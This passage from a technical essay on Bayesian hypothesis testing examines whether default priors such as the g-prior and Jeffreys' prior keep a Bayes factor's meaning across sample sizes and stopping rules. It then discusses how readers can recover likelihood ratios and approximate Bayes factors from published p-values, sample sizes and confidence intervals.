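Exactly repeating a design leaves the g-prior unchanged. In the fertiliser experiment, the prior variance is 0.70 with 20 pots and with 40, because the second row doubles both n and S. If the second batch of ten had also been at ±1, the prior variance would have stayed at 1, and the staged and pooled analyses would have agreed. The prior can also change while the sample size stays the same. If we double every dose in the first row, the variance falls from 0.70 to 0.17. The failure therefore comes from a change in the mix of covariates, not from the number of observations itself. It still counts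 against the g-prior under the definition in the 2026 paper, which covers sample size and other features of the sampling design.

In many studies the mix of covariate values hardly changes. Bayarri and colleagues (2012) require a default prior to approach a fixed distribution as the sample grows. They show that their prior, a version of the g-prior averaged over g, does so if researchers keep repeating a design or if the covariates are random draws from a stable population. Suppose doses are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 2. The g-prior's variance is then close to 0.75 in large samples. It typically varies by about 20% between studies with 20 observations, but by only 2% between studies with 2,000, so two large studies of the same population have nearly the same H1. The Bayes factor varies by roughly half as much as the variance.

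If the covariate has a trend, the prior keeps changing as the sample grows. Suppose a researcher measures something once a day to test whether its average is changing, with the date as the covariate. With g = σ = 1 and centred dates, the prior standard deviation for the change per day is 0.35 after 10 days and 0.035 after 100. The standard deviation for the change over the whole study is about 3.5 in both cases. Under H1, a typical daily change is therefore ten times smaller in the longer study, even though the process is the same.

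The g-prior also removes the dependence on precision that Cousins pointed out in Bayes factors with a fixed prior. Suppose one study has 20 observations at doses of ±1, another has 20 at doses of ±3, and both have p = 0.05. With a fixed prior variance of 1, the Bayes factors are 1.4 and 0.50, because the second study is three times as precise and its estimated slope is a third as large. With the g-prior, both are 1.4, because the wider doses narrow the prior in the same proportion as they make the estimate more precise.

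When outcomes are not normally distributed, the prior may depend on the results as well as the covariates. Suppose the outcome is whether a seed germinates. For such data, Li and Clyde describe a g-prior whose variance includes a constant estimated from the overall success rate. The constant is 4 if half the seeds germinate and 11 if a tenth of them do. H1 is therefore not fully fixed until the results come in, even if the researcher chose every dose in advance. The success rate settles as the sample grows, so this is mainly a problem in small studies.

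### The version without n

Zellner's original variance, gσ²/S, behaves very differently if g stays fixed while the study grows. The prior standard deviation is always √g standard errors, so it narrows in proportion to 1/√n when the mix of covariates is stable. Bartlett's suggestion for the paradox had the same effect. If we know σ, VS/σ² equals g, and the formula becomes

Bayes factor = exp(gz²/(2(g + 1))) ÷ √(g + 1).

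This contains neither n nor the covariates, so for a given g, the Bayes factor depends only on z, as a two-sided p-value does. The next table compares the two versions at p = 0.05.

| Observations | Variance σ²n/S | Variance 20σ²/S |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

The versions agree at 20 observations because g equals n there. In larger studies, the constant 1.4 fails the strong reading for the same reason that an e-value converted from a p-value does. If we have to estimate σ, the last column changes slightly with sample size, from 1.6 at 20 observations to 1.4 at 200.

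Some published rules for choosing g have this property over part or all of their range. Liang and colleagues list one that sets g to the square of the number of covariates. Another uses the larger of that square and n. With 15 covariates, this second rule keeps g at 225 until the study has more than 225 observations, after which g equals n. A third approach chooses the g that best fits the data. With one covariate and a known σ, it gives a Bayes factor of 2.1 for p = 0.05 at every sample size. Like the maximised likelihood ratio, this Bayes factor can never favour H0.

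Liang and colleagues prove a related result about consistency for a prior they call the hyper-g prior, which averages over g with weights that do not involve n. If H0 is true, its posterior probability under this prior does not approach 1 as n grows. It does approach 1 under the Zellner–Siow prior, where the weights depend on n. This result is compatible with invariance, because a prior whose formula contains n can stay the same as the sample grows. When the mix of covariates stays the same, S grows in proportion to n, so the ratio n/S keeps H1 fixed, while 1/S alone makes the effects that H1 predicts shrink.

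## Which default priors keep the invariance

Unlike the g-prior, some default priors give the same H1 at every sample size. De Heide and Grünwald sorted default priors into four types to find out which allow a researcher to stop a study early. These types also help show which default Bayes factors keep their meaning when the sample size changes.

| Type | What the prior depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
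| 0 | Nothing in the design (only for certain parameters that both hypotheses share) | 1/σ for an unknown standard deviation |
| I | Nothing in the design | Cauchy distribution for an effect size |
| II | The design, such as the covariates | The g-prior |
| III | The rule for stopping | Jeffreys' prior for a coin tossed until it gives a set number of heads |

Type III also includes improper priors that are not of type 0. A prior is improper if its weights add up to infinity, so it cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution. The published version of the paper, *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, merges types II and III, after a referee remarked that the difference between them was not that important.

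### An unknown standard deviation

The standard example assumes that we know the standard deviation, σ. Researchers usually have to estimate it, and H0 is then composite because "the mean is 0" allows any value of σ. Statisticians call σ a nuisance parameter because it appears in both hypotheses but is not what the researcher wants to learn about.

The usual default gives each value of σ a weight of 1/σ under both hypotheses. This prior is improper, but that does no harm, because any constant we multiply it by appears in both halves of the Bayes factor and cancels. Suppose that under H1 the effect size, which is the mean divided by σ, has a standard normal prior. Let R be the square of the sum of the measurements, divided by n + 1 times the sum of their squares. De Heide and Grünwald's formula is then

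Bayes factor = (1 − R)^(−n/2) ÷ √(n + 1).

Doubling every measurement leaves R unchanged, so the Bayes factor depends only on the ratios between the measurements. The distribution of those ratios doesn't depend on σ. H0 and H1 are therefore both simple hypotheses about the ratios, and the proof for simple hypotheses applies. A Bayes factor of 8 is 8 times as probable under H1 as under H0 at every sample size, whatever the true σ is. De Heide and Grünwald found the same in simulations with several values of σ, including runs that stopped early.

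Statisticians call 1/σ the right-Haar prior for changes of scale. Similar priors exist for some other nuisance parameters, such as a mean that both hypotheses share. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) proves that these priors keep the Bayes factor calibrated for every value of the nuisance parameter, if the stopping rule doesn't depend on the units of measurement. A researcher may stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20, but not when the sum of the squared measurements reaches 20, because that tends to happen sooner when σ is larger.

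Bayarri and colleagues give another reason for using 1/σ. Suppose we want to know which of two bell-shaped curves, each with an unknown centre and width, describes some measurements. Two measurements provide information only about the centre and width, so they should not favour either shape. With a weight of 1/σ and a flat prior for the centre, the Bayes factor for any two different measurements is 1. In the formula above, R is always 1/2 for a single measurement, which also gives a Bayes factor of 1.

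Some researchers have used the prior 1/σ² instead, which doesn't depend on the design either. The exponent in the formula then becomes −(n + 1)/2, and a single measurement gives a Bayes factor of 1.4 in favour of an effect, whatever the measured value. A reported Bayes factor of 8 should be 4.9 with 5 measurements and 7.7 with 100. An improper prior can therefore break the invariance even if its formula doesn't include the sample size.

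### Proper priors and a fixed true effect

The effect size cannot have a type 0 prior, because it appears only in H1. The standard Bayesian t-test gives it a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal. This prior is proper and has the same form in every study. Combined with the prior 1/σ for the standard deviation, it gives a Bayes factor that satisfies the strong reading of invariance.

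De Heide and Grünwald object that hardly anyone believes the Cauchy prior. They imagine a type of corn that averages 2 metres in height. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the prior implies a chance of about 1 in 19 that a new fertiliser will add at least 6 metres to the average height, compared with about one in a billion under a standard normal prior. They therefore tested what happens when the true effect is a fixed, plausible number that isn't drawn from the prior.

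In their simulation, wheat grows to an average of 1 metre under H0 and 1.3 metres under H1, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so the true effect under H1 is 0.3 standard deviations. They simulated 20,000 runs of ten plants under each hypothesis and calculated the Bayes factor with the Cauchy prior. As in Rouder's simulation, they compared the calculated odds with the proportion of runs that came from each hypothesis. The odds were slightly wrong. They then let each run continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 or the run had 25 plants. This time the odds were clearly wrong, and in runs that stopped early they were on average much too high.

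A simpler calculation shows why early stopping makes the error worse. Suppose the true effect is 0.3, we know the standard deviation, and the analyst uses the standard normal prior. A reported Bayes factor of 10 should then be 2.6 after 5 measurements, 4.5 after 10 and 12 after 25. If every run has 10 measurements, all the runs that report a Bayes factor of 10 have the same error. If runs instead stop as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 10, they stop at different sample sizes, and those that stop earliest overstate the evidence the most.

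Invariance still holds for the H1 with the analyst's prior, since a value of 10 multiplies the odds by 10 at every sample size. The correction that varies with sample size is for a different H1, "the effect is exactly 0.3". A reader who cares about an effect of 0.3 can calculate the likelihood ratio for that effect instead. With the g-prior, however, H1 itself can change as the study grows, so there may be no single H1 that all the reported values apply to.

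De Heide and Grünwald accept that no prior for the effect size can give exact calibration for every fixed effect. They ask only that the calculated odds stay reasonable when the prior is somewhat wrong, which they think happens at a fixed sample size but not with early stopping. This is a good reason to choose the prior more carefully when planning to stop early, but not a reason to think that the Bayes factor's meaning depends on sample size.

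### Jeffreys' prior for a coin

A default prior can depend on the stopping rule, for example in a test of whether a coin is fair. Under H0 the coin is fair, and under H1 its chance of heads, θ, could be anything else. Jeffreys proposed a general rule that sets the prior in proportion to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an experiment is expected to determine the parameter. Its advantage is that researchers get the same answer whether they describe the coin by its chance of heads or by its odds.

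One toss has a Fisher information of 1/(θ(1 − θ)). For a whole experiment, we multiply this by the expected number of tosses. If the researcher fixes n in advance, n is the same for every θ and so makes no difference to the shape of the prior, which is

1 ÷ (π√(θ(1 − θ))).

When the number of tosses is set in advance, the Jeffreys prior for a coin's bias is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, which has most of its weight near 0 and 1. It is the same for 20 tosses as for 2,000. De Heide and Grünwald classify the Jeffreys prior as type II because the general rule for deriving it depends on the design, but H1 stays the same across all studies that set n in advance.

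Now suppose the researcher tosses the coin until it has landed heads r times. The expected number of tosses is r/θ, so the prior becomes proportional to

1 ÷ (θ√(1 − θ)).

The prior now puts infinite weight near θ = 0, because a coin that almost never lands heads would need an enormous number of tosses. Unlike 1/σ, this improper prior appears only under H1, since a fair coin has no unknown θ. Its arbitrary constant therefore doesn't cancel, and we can make the Bayes factor any positive number by changing the constant.

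*Quantification of Statistical Evidence* (2026) uses an example with 3 successes in 12 trials. The next table treats these as coin tosses, with the third head on the last toss, and gives the Bayes factor under Jeffreys' prior for H1 over a fair coin.

| Plan | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Exactly 12 tosses | 1.08 |
| Until the third head, but at most 12 tosses | 1.28 |
| Until the third head, but at most 1,000 tosses | 0.78 |
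| Until the third head, with no maximum | undefined |

The tosses are the same in every row. These Bayes factors are all close to 1, but raising a maximum that had no effect on these tosses changes which hypothesis the evidence favours. P-values have a similar problem, as in Goodman's example of the two investigators. *Quantification of Statistical Evidence* gives a two-sided p-value of 0.146 if the researcher planned 12 trials and 0.066 if they planned to stop at the third success.

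Default priors for two-by-two tables also depend on the plan. De Heide and Grünwald's example is a survey that asks whether men and women vote differently. The usual default, from Gunel and Dickey, has four versions. The researcher chooses one according to which counts were fixed in advance, such as the total number of people or the numbers of men and women. Gunel and Dickey intended the prior odds to change with the plan too, so that the posterior odds would be the same whichever version applied. If a researcher starts from even odds under every plan, the posterior odds can differ between plans.

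### The likelihood principle

In the coin example, Jeffreys' prior violates the likelihood principle. *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) defines this as the idea that all the evidence from an experiment about an unknown quantity is contained in its likelihood function for the observed data. The law of likelihood is a rule for measuring the evidence for one hypothesis over another, whereas the likelihood principle restricts only what a measure of evidence may depend on. For our 12 tosses, the likelihood function is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁹ under all four plans, so the evidence about θ should be the same too.

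Many statisticians found the likelihood principle absurd because it rules out p-values and most other standard measures. It attracted wide attention in 1962, when Birnbaum derived it from two principles that they trusted more. The first is that a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the parameter, contains all the evidence. The second is that experiments nobody performed are irrelevant. Savage said that he came to take Bayesian statistics seriously only through the likelihood principle.

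A Bayes factor with a fixed prior satisfies the principle. Hendriksen and colleagues give a short proof that it doesn't depend on the stopping rule. The full data show that the stopping condition was met at this point, so the probability of stopping, given the data, is 1 under both hypotheses and cancels. The proof fails if the researcher uses the stopping rule to choose the prior.

The g-prior can also violate the principle, even though it doesn't depend on the stopping rule. With a known standard deviation of 1 and no intercept to estimate, one pot with a dose of 2 gives as much information about the slope as 400 pots with a dose of 0.1 each. If the estimated slope is 1.5 in both experiments, their likelihood functions are proportional. But with g = 1, the Bayes factor is 6.7 for the single pot and 4.4 for the 400.

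Chugg and colleagues conclude that default Bayes factors violate the strict form of the likelihood principle, as p-values do. How serious this is depends partly on whether we accept the principle, and many error statisticians don't. But it is awkward for objective Bayesians, who often use the principle to argue against p-values. James Berger co-wrote both the book defending the principle and the paper in which Bayarri and colleagues accept that default priors usually depend on features such as the sample size and the covariates. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, since the book's advice is only that violations "be avoided to the extent possible".

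### The case for using the design

Objective Bayesians can reasonably defend priors that use the covariates. A regression predicts how much the plants will grow and takes the doses as given. Looking at the doses therefore reveals nothing about the results, so a researcher can't use them to tilt the prior towards the answer the data will give.

The prior also needs a scale, because an improper prior for a coefficient leaves the Bayes factor undefined and an extremely wide one makes it depend on an arbitrary width. Bayarri and colleagues point out that getting the scale wrong by a factor of 2 does little harm with one coefficient, but with 50 it can change the Bayes factor by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. A rule based on the covariates at least sets all these scales consistently.

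They also judge default priors by explicit criteria, including consistency and the requirement that, for a fixed sample size, the Bayes factor grow without limit if the data fit one model overwhelmingly better than H0. By requiring a default prior to approach a fixed distribution as the sample grows, they concede that dependence on the design is undesirable, but treat it as tolerable in small studies.

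One could also reply that default priors were never meant to describe anyone's beliefs. De Heide and Grünwald tested this with a bet on a coin's chance of heads. The bettor wins 11 cents if that chance is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and loses 100 cents if it is within 0.01 of one half. Under Jeffreys' prior for a fixed number of tosses, the extreme values are ten times as probable as the middle ones, so the bet is slightly favourable. Most of the Bayesians they asked who were willing to use this prior refused the bet.

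If a prior is only a tool, it is not irrational to use different priors for different designs. But this reply also weakens the claim that the resulting Bayes factors are comparable, because two Bayes factors of 8 with different priors shift the odds of different hypotheses, even if nobody believed either prior. De Heide and Grünwald suggest that every default prior should be published with its suitable uses. Jeffreys' prior for a coin, for instance, would be suitable for tests with a fixed number of tosses but not for more complicated stopping rules.

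### Fixing the scale in advance

A simple remedy is to use the same prior whatever the stopping rule, such as Beta(1/2, 1/2) for the coin. The 12 tosses then have a Bayes factor of 1.08 under all four plans. This prior doesn't follow Jeffreys' general rule when the researcher stops at the third head, but the result obeys the likelihood principle and H1 stays the same.

For regression, we can calculate the prior's scale from the covariates of a reference population instead of those in the study. This amounts to using what Bayarri and colleagues call the intrinsic prior, the fixed limit that their default prior approaches in large samples from a stable population. With g = σ = 1, the prior variance is 1 divided by the average squared dose in the reference population. If the reference doses are spread evenly between 0 and 2, that average is 4/3 and the variance is 0.75, whether the researcher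 has filled 20, 23 or 34 pots.

This also solves the problem with the two batches of ten observations at ±1 and ±3. Suppose the reference population is split equally between these two ranges, which gives a prior variance of 0.2. If the batch at ±1 comes first, the Bayes factors for the two stages are 0.78 and 20.3. If the batch at ±3 comes first, they are 10.6 and 1.5. The product of the unrounded values is 15.9 in both orders, the same as in the pooled analysis. Switching from grams to milligrams still makes no difference, as long as we convert the reference doses too.

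The remedy, a prior based on a reference population, has a drawback when a regression has several covariates. Unlike the g-prior, it generally does not give a Bayes factor of 1 when there are just enough observations to fit the regression perfectly.

A more serious difficulty is that someone has to choose the reference population. If laboratory A uses reference doses between 0 and 2 and laboratory B uses 0 to 4, B's prior variance is a quarter of A's. In a large study with g = σ = 1, B's Bayes factor in favour of an effect will be about twice A's if the estimated slope is close to 0, but only about a quarter of A's if the estimated slope is 1. More data will not make their Bayes factors agree, because the laboratories are testing different versions of H1. But each laboratory's Bayes factors keep their meaning at every sample size, and because both have published their reference populations,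 a reader can recalculate one laboratory's result with the other's prior.

Some covariates, such as the date, have no stable population. For these, the researcher has to set the scale directly, for example by stating how large a change per year would be plausible, and use the same figure whether the study lasts ten days or ten years.

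## Reading published p-values together with their sample sizes

Few papers report a likelihood ratio or a Bayes factor. Of the 130 ecology papers that Arno and colleagues reviewed, just one reported a likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence. Most papers report a p-value and a sample size, so it matters how much a reader can work out from those two numbers.

In the standard example, a reader can calculate the likelihood ratio for any mean μ over a mean of 0 from the p-value, the direction of the effect and the sample size n. The p-value and direction give z, and the ratio is exp(μz√n − nμ²/2). Lew (2013) defends p-values on this basis in *To P or not to P*, arguing that a p-value conveys evidence by identifying a likelihood function, the curve that shows how well each possible effect size explains the data. The same p-value corresponds to a different curve at each sample size, so a reader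 needs both numbers.

Lew simulated a million t-tests on two groups of ten, with true differences spread evenly between −4 and 4 standard deviations. Among the tests that gave a two-sided p-value close to 0.01, the distribution of true differences matched the likelihood function. By his figures, p = 0.01 supports a difference of 1.5 standard deviations about 17 times as strongly as no difference, and a difference of 2 about six times as strongly. Both ratios roughly double if the reader also knows that the observed difference was positive, because when there is no true difference, half of the p-values near 0.01 come from negative observed differences.

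Lew also compares a one-sided p-value of 0.025 from groups of 3 with the same value from groups of 100. The observed difference is about 2.3 standard deviations in the small study and 0.28 in the large one. He accepts that the strength of evidence behind a p-value varies with sample size. But he thinks it is a mistake to ask only which study is stronger evidence against H0, because evidence also has specificity, his term for how narrowly it singles out an effect size.

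The two imaginary drug trials both have p = 0.05, and in both the best-fitting mean explains the data 6.8 times as well as a mean of 0. But the means that explain the data at least an eighth as well as the best one run from −0.02 to 0.89 with 20 patients, and from −0.002 to 0.089 with 2,000. Lew is right that the p-value and the sample size together contain this information. However, the likelihood function, not the p-value, then measures the evidence, and he himself calls it "a superior tool" for interpreting results.

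Lew's argument requires the reader to know which test the researchers used, the direction of the effect, and whether the p-value is one-sided or two-sided. It also requires an exact p-value that has not been corrected for multiple comparisons or early stopping. Lew tested the last requirement with a simulation in which he added five observations to each group of five if the first p-value fell between 0.05 and 0.15. The uncorrected p-values were no longer uniformly distributed under H0, but p = 0.005 from groups of ten still corresponded to the usual likelihood function.

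In regression, the reader needs the standard error of the slope instead of the sample size, because the precision also depends on the covariates.

### Using a published confidence interval

Many papers give the standard error indirectly, through a 95% confidence interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Perneger (2021) points out that readers of a clinical trial can use the estimate and its interval to compare no effect with the effect the researchers planned the trial to detect. An advantage of this H1 is that the researchers chose it before they saw the data.

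CAPRIE, for example, was a large trial of two drugs that prevent blood clots, clopidogrel and aspirin. According to the medical reference site GPnotebook, there were 939 atherosclerotic events with clopidogrel and 1,031 with aspirin. Clopidogrel reduced the risk by 8.7% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 16.5%, p = 0.043).

The calculation uses the logarithm of the relative risk, which has an approximately normal distribution. The estimate is ln 0.913 = −0.091, and the interval runs from ln 0.835 to ln 0.997. Its width is 0.177, so the standard error is 0.177/3.92 = 0.045 and the estimate is 2.01 standard errors from 0. A 20% reduction would be 4.93 standard errors from 0. With D = 4.93 and z = 2.01, the formula ln LR = Dz − D²/2 gives 4.93 × 2.01 − 4.93²/2 = −2.2, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.1.

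| Risk reduction under H1 | LR over no difference |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 |
| 10% | 7 |
| 15% | 2 |
| 20% | 0.1 |
| 25% | below 0.001 |

The data favour a 10% reduction over no difference by 7 to 1, but favour no difference over a 20% reduction by about 9 to 1. A doctor who would switch drugs only for a 20% reduction can learn this from the interval, but not from "p = 0.043".

### Two corrections with the same square root

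Some statisticians have proposed simpler corrections that need only p and n. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1982 that researchers convert every p-value to a standard sample size of 100. Lakens (2018), in *Calculating standardized p-values and alpha levels (Good, 1982)*, gives the formula as

standardised p = p × √(n/100).

Multiplying a p-value by √(n/100), where n is the sample size, adjusts it to a standard sample of 100. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.022 in the trial with 20 patients and 0.22 in the trial with 2,000. The adjusted value is no longer a probability and can exceed 1. For example, a p-value of 0.2 with 10,000 patients becomes 2.

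Wagenmakers's 3p√n rule converts a p-value into an approximate Bayes factor. As Bayesian Spectacles' *From p-values to Bayes Factors with 3p√n* explains, for p-values up to 0.10 the rule is

Bayes factor in favour of H0 ≈ 3p√n.

For p between 0.10 and 0.50, the approximation becomes √(pn), and above 0.50 it becomes √n times the fourth root of p. With p = 0.05, the trial with 20 patients has a Bayes factor of 0.67, which slightly favours an effect, and the trial with 2,000 has a Bayes factor of 6.7 in favour of no effect. The exact values with a standard normal prior are 0.74 and 6.6.

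The rule works because the Bayes factor in favour of H0 is close to √n × exp(−z²/2) in large samples, and exp(−z²/2) happens to be close to 3p for p-values around 0.05. The approximation gets worse for very small p-values. At p = 0.001, 3p is 0.003 but exp(−z²/2) is 0.0045, so the rule overstates the evidence against H0 by about half.

The approximate Bayes factor is 30 times Good's standardised p-value. Good's formula contains no prior, but it corrects for sample size in the same way as a Bayes factor with a fixed prior. With a standard normal prior, a standardised p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor in favour of H0 of 1.4 with 20 measurements, 1.5 with 100 and 1.9 with 10,000. The standardised p-value therefore comes much closer than the ordinary p-value to satisfying the strong reading of invariance.

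The 3p√n rule assumes a unit-information prior, which contains as much information as one observation (in the standard example, the standard normal prior). Aust and colleagues add that the estimate must be approximately normally distributed, the prior must be smooth and much wider than the standard error, and the p-value must be uncorrected. When they compared Jeffreys's approximation, on which the rule is based, with the usual default Bayes factor for 704 published t-tests, the error exceeded a factor of 3 only in very small samples. The R Project's manual page for *p_to_bf*, a function that applies the rule, gives a stronger warning that it rests on "a vast amount of assumptions".

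Choosing n can also be difficult. In CAPRIE, the precision depends on the 1,970 events rather than on the number of patients. With n = 1,970, the rule gives 3 × 0.043 × √1,970, or 5.7 in favour of no difference. But the prior behind this number is implausibly wide, because it contains only as much information about relative risk as one event. It gives a probability of about a third that one drug has more than seven times the risk of the other. If the prior instead has a standard deviation of 0.2 for the logarithm of the relative risk, so that typical effects are around 20%, the Bayes factor is 1.5 in favour of a difference.

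For readers who doubt the unit-information prior, Bayesian Spectacles recommends a range of Bayes factors. One end is Jeffreys's value, and the other comes from the normal prior centred on H0 that gives the strongest evidence against H0. For CAPRIE, the range runs from 5.7 to 1 in favour of no difference to 2.3 to 1 in favour of a difference. This range is wide, but the trial is not strong evidence against H0 under any normal prior centred there.

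### Applying the correction to 71,126 results

*Generalized Jeffreys's approximate objective Bayes factor* (Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues, 2025) extended the approximation to tests of several parameters at once and applied it to 71,126 results from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. It left out survival analyses because the registry usually omits the number of events. Of the 30,790 results with p ≤ 0.05, 4,088 had a Bayes factor that favoured H0. More than a third of the significant results either favoured H0 or favoured an effect by less than 3 to 1.

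Velidi and colleagues suggest that the 4,088 results are false alarms, because the share of all results that are significant at a threshold but favour H0 is close to the threshold itself. But false alarms at the 0.05 level should make up 5% of all results only if H0 is true in every test, and in that case only 5% of the results would be significant, whereas 43% are. Even if H0 were true for every non-significant result, we should expect only about 2,100 false alarms. Unless researchers often leave out non-significant results, at least half of the 4,088 must have another explanation, such as small real effects in large trials.

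### Lowering the threshold as the sample grows

*The American Statistician* published a proposal that keeps significance tests but changes the threshold. *Blending Bayesian and Classical Tools to Define Optimal Sample-Size-Dependent Significance Levels* (2019) recommends choosing the test that minimises

aα + bβ,

where α is the probability of rejecting H0 if it is true and β is the probability of failing to reject it if it is false. The weights a and b combine the cost of each error with the prior probability of the hypothesis concerned. The best test rejects H0 when the likelihood ratio exceeds a/b.

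If the weights are equal in the standard example, the test rejects H0 when the sample mean exceeds 0.25. The significance level is then Φ(−√n/4), which is 16% with 16 measurements and 0.6% with 100. A researcher who considers false alarms four times as serious as misses would use a level of 4.5% with 16 measurements.

When H1 is composite, the method averages over a prior. In the paper's first example, one of eight patients improves with the old treatment and four of eight with the new one. Uniform priors for the success rates, equal prior odds and equal losses for the two types of error give a significance level of 12.45%, and the test rejects the hypothesis that the treatments are equally good. With 20 patients per group, the level falls to 9.95%.

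Rejection here means only that the Bayes factor favours a difference, possibly by very little. In the first example, the data are 1.6 times as probable under H1 as under H0. (The paper prints 0.661 for the inverse of this ratio, but its formula gives 0.611.) A reader also can't compare just any published p-value with the new threshold, because the method calculates its own p-value by ranking the possible results by their Bayes factors. For the eight-patient groups, this p-value is 0.092. Two standard tests give 0.106 and 0.282, which are on opposite sides of the 12.45% threshold.

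### Words in place of thresholds

Muff and colleagues proposed that ecologists stop calling results "significant" and describe p-values in the language of evidence. They would call a p-value above 0.1 "little or no evidence" and one of 0.001 "strong evidence". Hartig and Barraquand (2022) replied in *The evidence contained in the p-value is context-dependent* that readers would assume two studies with "strong evidence" make an effect equally probable, which the p-values don't justify.

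In simulated t-tests with about 10% and about 80% power, the probability of an effect for a given p-value depended on the sample size. This probability was calculated using a default Bayes factor and even prior odds. For most p-values above 0.1, H0 was more probable than H1, so a result described as "little or no evidence" against H0 could be evidence for H0.

The same p-value can correspond to very different Bayes factors at different sample sizes. With a standard normal prior, p = 0.001 favours an effect by 38 to 1 with 20 measurements and by 5 to 1 with 2,000, but it slightly favours H0 with 100,000. A p-value of 0.2 favours H0 by 2 to 1 with 20 measurements and by 20 to 1 with 2,000. Aust and colleagues find that labels for p-values match the similar labels usually used for Bayes factors only at a sample size of about 8.

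Hartig and Barraquand recommend giving the p-value as a number or calculating a Bayes factor. They acknowledge that the Bayes factor depends on its prior, and their simulation does too.

### Recalculated likelihood ratios in ecology and medicine

Arno and colleagues checked how often likelihood ratios and p-values disagree in published research. They examined 1,084 test statistics from 130 papers in five journals, 855 of which included enough information to calculate a likelihood ratio. In 10 cases the ratio was above 100 although p was above 0.05, and in 15 cases it was below 10 although p was below 0.05. These clear conflicts make up about 3% of the ratios.

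They calculated the ratios from statistics such as F, t and chi-squared, which makes them maximised likelihood ratios. For a single parameter, such a ratio depends almost entirely on the p-value. In large samples it falls below 10 whenever p is above 0.032, so a significant p-value between 0.032 and 0.05 automatically produces a "conflict".

Nine of the 10 opposite cases came from F-tests, mostly with many parameters. Extra parameters improve the fit even if they have no real effect. In a large sample, a test of ten useless parameters gives a maximised likelihood ratio above 100 about half the time.

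Arno and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers released four types of young salmon, including wild and farmed fish, at three sites and tested whether the differences between types varied by site. For 2020 the likelihood ratio was 24.8 and p was 0.38. Arno and colleagues call this strong evidence that a reader of the p-value would have dismissed. But the test adds six parameters, and even if they were all useless, a ratio of at least 24.8 would occur about 38% of the time. The Akaike information criterion, a common way to compare models, divides the ratio by e (about 2.7) for each extra parameter, so it would favour the simpler model by about 16 to 1.

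The study therefore shows that maximised likelihood ratios and p-values treat extra parameters differently. It doesn't show how the evidence behind a p-value changes with sample size, because showing this would require likelihood ratios for effects fixed in advance.

In *Evaluating evidential strength of statistically nonsignificant meta-analyses with likelihood ratios*, Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues (2026) calculated both kinds of ratio for 936 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews of medical treatments, all with p-values between 0.05 and 0.20. When H1 was the observed effect, 74% of the ratios weakly favoured an effect, 26% were inconclusive and none favoured H0. This was almost inevitable, because a maximised ratio never favours H0 and p-values in that range give ratios between 2.3 and 6.8.

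They then compared H0 with fixed effect sizes in the 732 meta-analyses for which agreed thresholds existed. The data supported H0 over a small effect in 20% of these, over a medium effect in 55% and over a large effect in 75%. These figures are more useful to a doctor, who can decide which effect would matter before looking at the data.

### Combining published studies

A reader with several studies can add their log likelihood ratios for each possible effect. *Likelihood Ratio Meta-Analysis* (Dormuth, 2023) demonstrated such a method on data from 20,221 people who had started taking a biologic drug for rheumatoid arthritis, to see whether those who also took an older type of drug were less likely to stop the biologic. Both the new method and a standard meta-analysis gave an estimated rate of stopping 0.90 times that of the others. The standard 95% interval, 0.81 to 0.99, excludes 1, but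 the likelihood method's "intrinsic" interval, 0.79 to 1.02, includes it.

Dormuth also imagined researchers adding the largest database only after seeing the earlier results. The intrinsic interval stayed the same, but he considers the standard interval uninterpretable in that case. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* explains that likelihood ratios need no adjustment for such decisions, for the same reason they need none for a stopping rule.

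This is true when we compare two fixed effects. The widths Dormuth reports suggest that his interval contains every effect that explains the data at least a twentieth as well as the best-fitting one, which would make it about 25% wider than a standard interval. Such an interval depends on maximised ratios, so researchers who kept adding studies and recalculating it would eventually exclude 1 even if the older drugs made no difference. This would usually take longer than with a standard interval.
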